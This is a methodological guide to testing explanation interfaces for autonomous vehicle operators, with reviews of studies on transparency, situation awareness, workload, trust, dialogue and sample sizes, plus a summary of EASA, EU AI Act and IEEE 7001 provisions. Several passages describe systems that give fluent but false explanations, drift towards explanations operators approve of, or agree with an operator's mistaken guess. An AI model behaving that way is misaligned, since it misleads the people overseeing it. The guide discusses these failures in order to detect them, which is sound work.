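An interface that learns from operators' approval can drift towards explanations that they accept but misunderstand, so a builder has to test what operators can do with an explanation as well as whether they like it. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies which found that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

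The team should check that explanations are faithful to the system before recruiting participants, because a false but persuasive explanation can score well on most measures that involve people. Satisfaction and trust ratings come last because they can rise while performance falls.

### Faithfulness, without any operators

The team needs missions in which it knows what caused the vehicle's behaviour because it set up the causes itself. A simulator can make the spiralling vehicle climb to get a GPS fix, to reach a safe depth, because of a buoyancy fault, or because a second operator ordered it. The team runs each mission, collects the interface's explanation, and separately counts the causes it includes that played no part and the actual causes it omits.

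The team then changes one thing at a time. If it removes the buoyancy fault and the explanation stays the same, the explanation did not depend on the fault. If it renames the survey area and the stated reason changes, the explanation depends on something irrelevant. Researchers apply the same logic when they plant hints for language models or edit a driving model's reasoning.

The team should report results for each kind of event, because a single average can hide important failures. If 55 of 60 test climbs are for GPS fixes, a generator that always answers "GPS fix" is right 92% of the time but wrong about every fault. Even 60 correct explanations out of 60 are compatible with a true error rate of about 5%, and they provide no evidence about causes missing from the test set.

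### Predicting what the system will do

An operator with a good mental model can predict the system's behaviour, so the next test is to describe a situation and ask the operator what the vehicle will do. The right answer is whatever the system does, even if that is a mistake. The CW-Net team used this test on its explanations of a self-driving car.

People can often predict what a system will do without having understood any explanation. Suppose a test has 12 questions, and common sense gives the right answer to nine of them. Someone who has learned nothing from the explanations can still score 75%, and only the other three questions can show whether the explanations worked. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues get a baseline for each person by asking for predictions before showing any explanation. A builder should also write more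 questions where common sense gives the wrong answer. A good example is a question about two adjacent survey areas, because many people would expect the vehicle to take a GPS fix before the second survey, and it may not.

An operator can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Asking "why do you think so?" after each answer takes a few seconds and shows when this has happened.

### Situation awareness

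Situation awareness changes from minute to minute, so researchers usually measure it during a mission. In the freeze technique, which Endsley described, the experimenter pauses the simulation and asks the operator about the situation at that moment.

Robb and colleagues used a version of this to study what MIRIAM's chat window added to SeeTrack, the map and status tables that operators already had. Their 16 participants all worked for SeeTrack's manufacturer. The researchers avoided novices, who might have relied on the chat only because the map was unfamiliar. Each participant followed one simulated mission and answered eight questions covering Endsley's three levels. One question was whether the battery would last to the recovery point. "Don't know" counted as wrong. After each answer, participants said whether it had come from the chat, SeeTrack or both.

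Participants answered 85.2% of the questions correctly on average. They used the chat for an average of 6.3 of the eight answers and SeeTrack for 3.9, using both for some, although they knew SeeTrack well and had never used the chat. Those who took more answers from the chat tended to get more right (a correlation of 0.72), and those who took more from SeeTrack tended to get fewer right (−0.58). Both correlations control for how strongly each person preferred to think in diagrams, since people with that preference used the chat less and scored lower.

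Robb and colleagues take this as evidence that chat can improve awareness compared with graphics alone. The study can't show this, because nobody did the task with graphics alone. Engineers who were more alert or curious may have both asked more questions and followed the mission better. The two correlations are also nearly the same finding, since people who get more answers from the chat tend to get fewer from the map. With 16 people, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9.

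If participants could consult the screen during a pause, a high score shows that they could look up a fact quickly, which is useful but does not show that they already knew it. Blanking the displays during the pause would test what they already knew. The fairest follow-up would give each operator one mission with chat and one without, and vary the order.

A single awareness score can also hide where an explanation helped. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews a study by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people followed a supply-carrying robot through a display with four amounts of information. Adding the robot's predicted outcomes to its reasons improved people's answers about why it acted and what would happen next. Their answers about its current status did not change, and adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further improvement.

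### Task performance

The best-known test of operators' decisions is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent offered two plans and recommended Plan A. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because it did not fit external information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays.

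Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the simplest one. The first row and last column of this table are calculated from those figures.

| What the agent showed | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| The plan and its reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
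| The plan, its reasons and its uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the plan did little better than the 62.5% of missions they would have got right by always accepting Plan A. Showing the reasons for a plan helped people both to accept good plans and to reject bad ones. Showing the uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, helped them almost only to reject bad ones.

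The last column depends heavily on how often the agent fails. If the agent were right in 95% of missions and people kept the acceptance and rejection rates in the bottom row, they would decide correctly 89% of the time, which is worse than always accepting. People would probably question a more reliable agent less, but they might miss a larger share of its errors. A builder should report the two rates separately and weigh them by the harm each error could do, since rejecting a good survey plan might waste an hour, while accepting a bad one might lose the vehicle.

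In this study, only the recommendation could be wrong. The supporting information was always accurate, so the results don't show how false explanations affect operators.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the participants as college students and reports a replication by Stowers and colleagues with a slightly different display. People again performed best with the most information, but this time they took longer to decide.

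Later work mostly agrees. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, just over half of them military. They found a promising effect of transparency on awareness and performance when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, though results varied with the task and the display. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who saw more of the reasoning behind a vehicle recommendation used it more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. Information about the system's confidence did not improve accuracy, which is a reason for caution about interfaces that rely on labels such as "medium confidence" to make operators careful.

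### Workload

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate the demands of a task, including mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Mercado and colleagues found that neither workload nor response time rose as the agent showed more information.

A low workload rating can be a bad sign. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, performance is best at moderate workload, and people who have too little to do become bored and less vigilant. An explanation could also lower the rating by persuading operators to stop checking the system. Workload is therefore easiest to interpret alongside accuracy, because a drop in effort is a gain if decisions improve but a warning if operators miss more errors.

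Questionnaires can also miss effort that shows up in physical measurements. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention an experiment in which measurements of operators' pupils suggested that added information might increase effort. If an interface is meant for several vehicles, the team should test it with several, or give participants a second task, such as answering radio messages, and count how many messages they miss.

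### Knowing when to intervene

In the Mercado study, the software stopped and prompted the operator for a decision every time. A pilot watching a vehicle climb gets no prompt and has to notice that something is wrong. A test of intervention therefore has to run without prompts and should record how many faults operators miss, how often they interrupt normal behaviour, and how long they take to act.

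The system's behaviour and its explanation can each be right or wrong, and a thorough test includes all four combinations.

| Why the vehicle is rising | What the interface reports | The right response | What a mistake reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS fix | GPS fix | Let it continue | A needless abort shows too little reliance |
| Buoyancy fault | Buoyancy fault | Intervene | Waiting shows that the warning was unclear |
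| Buoyancy fault | GPS fix | Notice the mismatch and intervene | Waiting shows overreliance on the explanation |
| GPS fix | Buoyancy fault | Check the other data before aborting | An immediate abort also shows overreliance on the explanation |

Most studies of vehicle operators leave out the cases in the last two rows, although a generator built on a surrogate model or a language model can produce both. The builder has to plan to include them, because a fluent false explanation is likely to be rare in a short trial.

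The proportion of faults also needs thought. If every third climb is a fault, participants become more suspicious than any operator of a reliable vehicle would be. If faults are as rare as in real life, a one-hour session may contain none. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* approaches this by varying both reliability and the amount of information, so that the effect of one can be compared at different levels of the other.

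The vehicle-selection task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used software that recommended the wrong vehicle in 20% of missions. In some of the others, the software made a visible mistake too small to change the recommendation, so participants could not succeed by rejecting the advice whenever they spotted an error. In the vehicle's case, a harmless mistake like this would be a position estimate that is slightly off during a normal climb.

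More explanation does not always improve these decisions. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy with help from an agent that sometimes recommended changing route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants accepted fewer of its bad recommendations than when it gave none. When it also gave the age of the fog report, the improvement disappeared. The age was hard to interpret because an hour-old report might or might not still be accurate.

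In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons no longer helped them in general. The reasons seemed to do the most harm to people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. An operator who can already see the relevant facts may gain less from an explanation and may rely on it instead of checking them.

### Satisfaction and trust

In the first convoy experiment, people who saw no reasons and people who saw the age of the report trusted the agent more but performed worse than those who got the plain reason. A team that had collected only trust ratings would have chosen one of the two worse designs.

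A typical trust questionnaire asks people to rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating is meaningful only when compared with how much trust the system deserves. Researchers can make this comparison by collecting a rating after every mission and checking whether trust is higher for the missions the system handled well.

Satisfaction ratings also depend on what the question covers. Robb and colleagues' participants gave the combined interface a usability score of about 76 out of 100, but their median satisfaction with the chat alone was 3 out of 5. The COMPASS study of explanation styles and the comparison of brief and full answers from MIRIAM both relied on ratings, so neither can show whether operators would have made better decisions.

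Ratings can't replace the earlier tests, but they are still useful. Operators will stop consulting an interface that irritates them, however accurate it is, and their comments can show the team what to fix.

### Does a dialogue work better than a report?

A dialogue manager takes a lot of work to build, so it has to do better than a written report with the same content. Mindlin and colleagues compared the two with 200 members of the public, who learned about a model that sorts people by income. In the learning phase, each participant guessed the model's prediction for a person, saw the real prediction with explanations, and then guessed again after some of the person's details had changed. The only difference between the two groups was that one received all the explanations in a report, while the other chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window.

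At the end, participants predicted how the model would classify the ten people they had met at the start. The dialogue group understood the model better (p < 0.004). A p-value measures how surprising the result would be if the interface made no difference, not how large the difference is. If the groups were equal in size, a p-value just under 0.004 would mean that a randomly chosen dialogue user beat a randomly chosen reader of the report about 62% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% expected if there were no difference.

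The study isolates the effect of the interface well because both groups had access to the same content. However, participants picked from fixed questions, which avoided the hardest part of a conversation, where software can misread a question or invent an answer. Income is also a familiar subject, and the final test measured whether people could predict the model's output, not whether they could notice its errors.

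*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023) reviewed 48 studies of interactive explanations and found that people rated them as more useful and performed better with the AI, but took longer. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. The extra time could cancel the benefit for an operator in an emergency but be worthwhile before launch.

#### Conversation and overreliance

There are good reasons to expect a conversation to reduce overreliance. An operator can ask about a point they doubt, supply a fact the system lacks, and trace a reason back to the sensor reading behind it. The prediction result supports part of this case, because someone who knows how a system behaves can more easily notice when it behaves differently.

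The evidence that explanations can fail to help operators is more direct. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (Gaole He and colleagues, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard, both of which explained an AI system's advice. People who used the conversational interface understood the system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied too much on the advice, and a version of the conversational interface that used a language model increased this overreliance. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people given explanations believe they understand more than they do.

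A conversational system can also agree with an operator's mistake, as the strongly agreeable model in Naveed and Fain's test usually did. A pilot who asks "It's just a GPS fix, isn't it?" could be told yes and treat that as confirmation.

Asking for information may not make people think harder about it, either. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 73 students, who chose between two vehicles for each of 150 missions. In one block, participants decided whether to open the detailed reasons behind a recommendation. They opened the reasons in 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a wrong choice would cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

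In this study, the fuller fixed display sped up decisions but did not improve accuracy. Across all the group's experiments with the task, it also improved accuracy. An interface that gives reasons only on request may therefore omit them when a mistake would have serious consequences, so builders should put warnings and alternative explanations in the first message.

On present evidence, dialogue is a reasonable way to help operators learn how a system behaves, but a poor safeguard against its mistakes. These two findings come from different tests and are compatible. Most of a system's behaviour is routine, so a person can become good at predicting it without getting better at spotting exceptions. Neither the income study nor the comparison with a dashboard involved professional operators, who have more training and more to lose. A team that adds a chat window should run the four combinations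 of right and wrong explanations with and without it.

### What 21 participants can show

Studies of vehicle operators are small because there are few operators. A typical study has 21 participants. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the effect and on whether each person tries every version.

Let *d* be the effect size in standard deviations. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate numbers are:

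- two separate groups: people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²
- the same people using both versions: people in total = 7.85 ÷ d²

In the second formula, *d* is relative to the variation in each person's difference between versions. The formulas give slightly too few people for small samples, and the table corrects for that. The last column uses an effect of 0.43, which Tatasciore and colleagues took from their earlier studies of detailed displays to plan their experiment.

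| How the study uses 21 people | Smallest effect it detects 80% of the time | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of 7, comparing two of them | 1.6 | 11% |
| Two groups, of 10 and 11 | 1.3 | 15% |
| All 21 use both versions | 0.64 | 47% |

An effect size of 0.8 is large by convention, so three groups of seven people can reliably detect only very large differences. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that they needed 73 people to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, even though each person used every version. An 80% chance would require about 45 people.

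In Robb and colleagues' study, awareness scores averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. Suppose operators without chat scored the same, and a team wanted to show that a new explanation raises the score. With seven people per group, the improvement would have to be about 18 points (1.6 × 11.4) for the team to detect it reliably. The maximum score is only 14.8 points above the average, so the study could not reliably detect even the largest possible improvement. To detect a gain of 5 points, the team would need about 83 people per group. Making the questions harder would help more than recruiting a few more people.

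A non-significant result from 21 people is therefore weak evidence about whether two explanations differ. When the difference is significant in a study this small, the true difference is often smaller than the observed one, because only an unusually large observed difference reaches significance.

Small studies are much better for finding faults in the interface than for proving safety. If a phrase confuses one operator in ten, there is an 89% chance that it will confuse at least one of 21 participants. But if all 21 notice a false explanation, the true share of operators who would miss it could still be as high as 13%.

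Having each person judge many missions makes their individual score more precise, but the sample is still 21 people, not 500, so the analysis has to treat answers from the same person as related. Where experts are scarce, a team can have each expert use every version, in varied order, and run the larger comparison with trained students. The team can also choose one main measure before collecting data.

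### What regulators and standards ask for

Three documents are most directly relevant to explanations for operators. Their provisions differ, and none sets a minimum standard for how well an operator must understand a system.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from "operational explainability", which is for the people who use the system in service. Applicants should identify which outputs need an explanation and present it clearly, at a time that suits the urgency of the situation. The level of detail should fit the task and the user's expertise, and users should be able to ask for more. Applicants should also make sure that explanations are valid and let users judge whether the system's decisions are appropriate. Testing faithfulness,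 prediction and intervention would provide evidence for these last two points, but trust ratings would not.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require the system to converse with them, or even to explain every action.

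The Act's original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A team should check the consolidated text before planning around any of these dates.

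Some of these systems fall outside Article 14. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so a naval mine-hunting vehicle would be exempt. For cars and aircraft, it leaves the requirements to those sectors' own rules. A civilian survey vehicle would come under the article only if its AI fell into a high-risk category.

**IEEE 7001**, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 (none) to 5, separately for groups such as users, accident investigators and the general public. For users, the lower levels require documentation and interactive training. At the next level, the system briefly explains its latest action on request, as MIRIAM does in its reply about the spiral. The level above requires it to say what it would do in a given situation, as a planner does when it answers a "what if?" question. At the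 highest level, it explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanations to the user. An assessor can check for these functions without testing any operators, so a high level shows that explanations are available but not that operators understand them.
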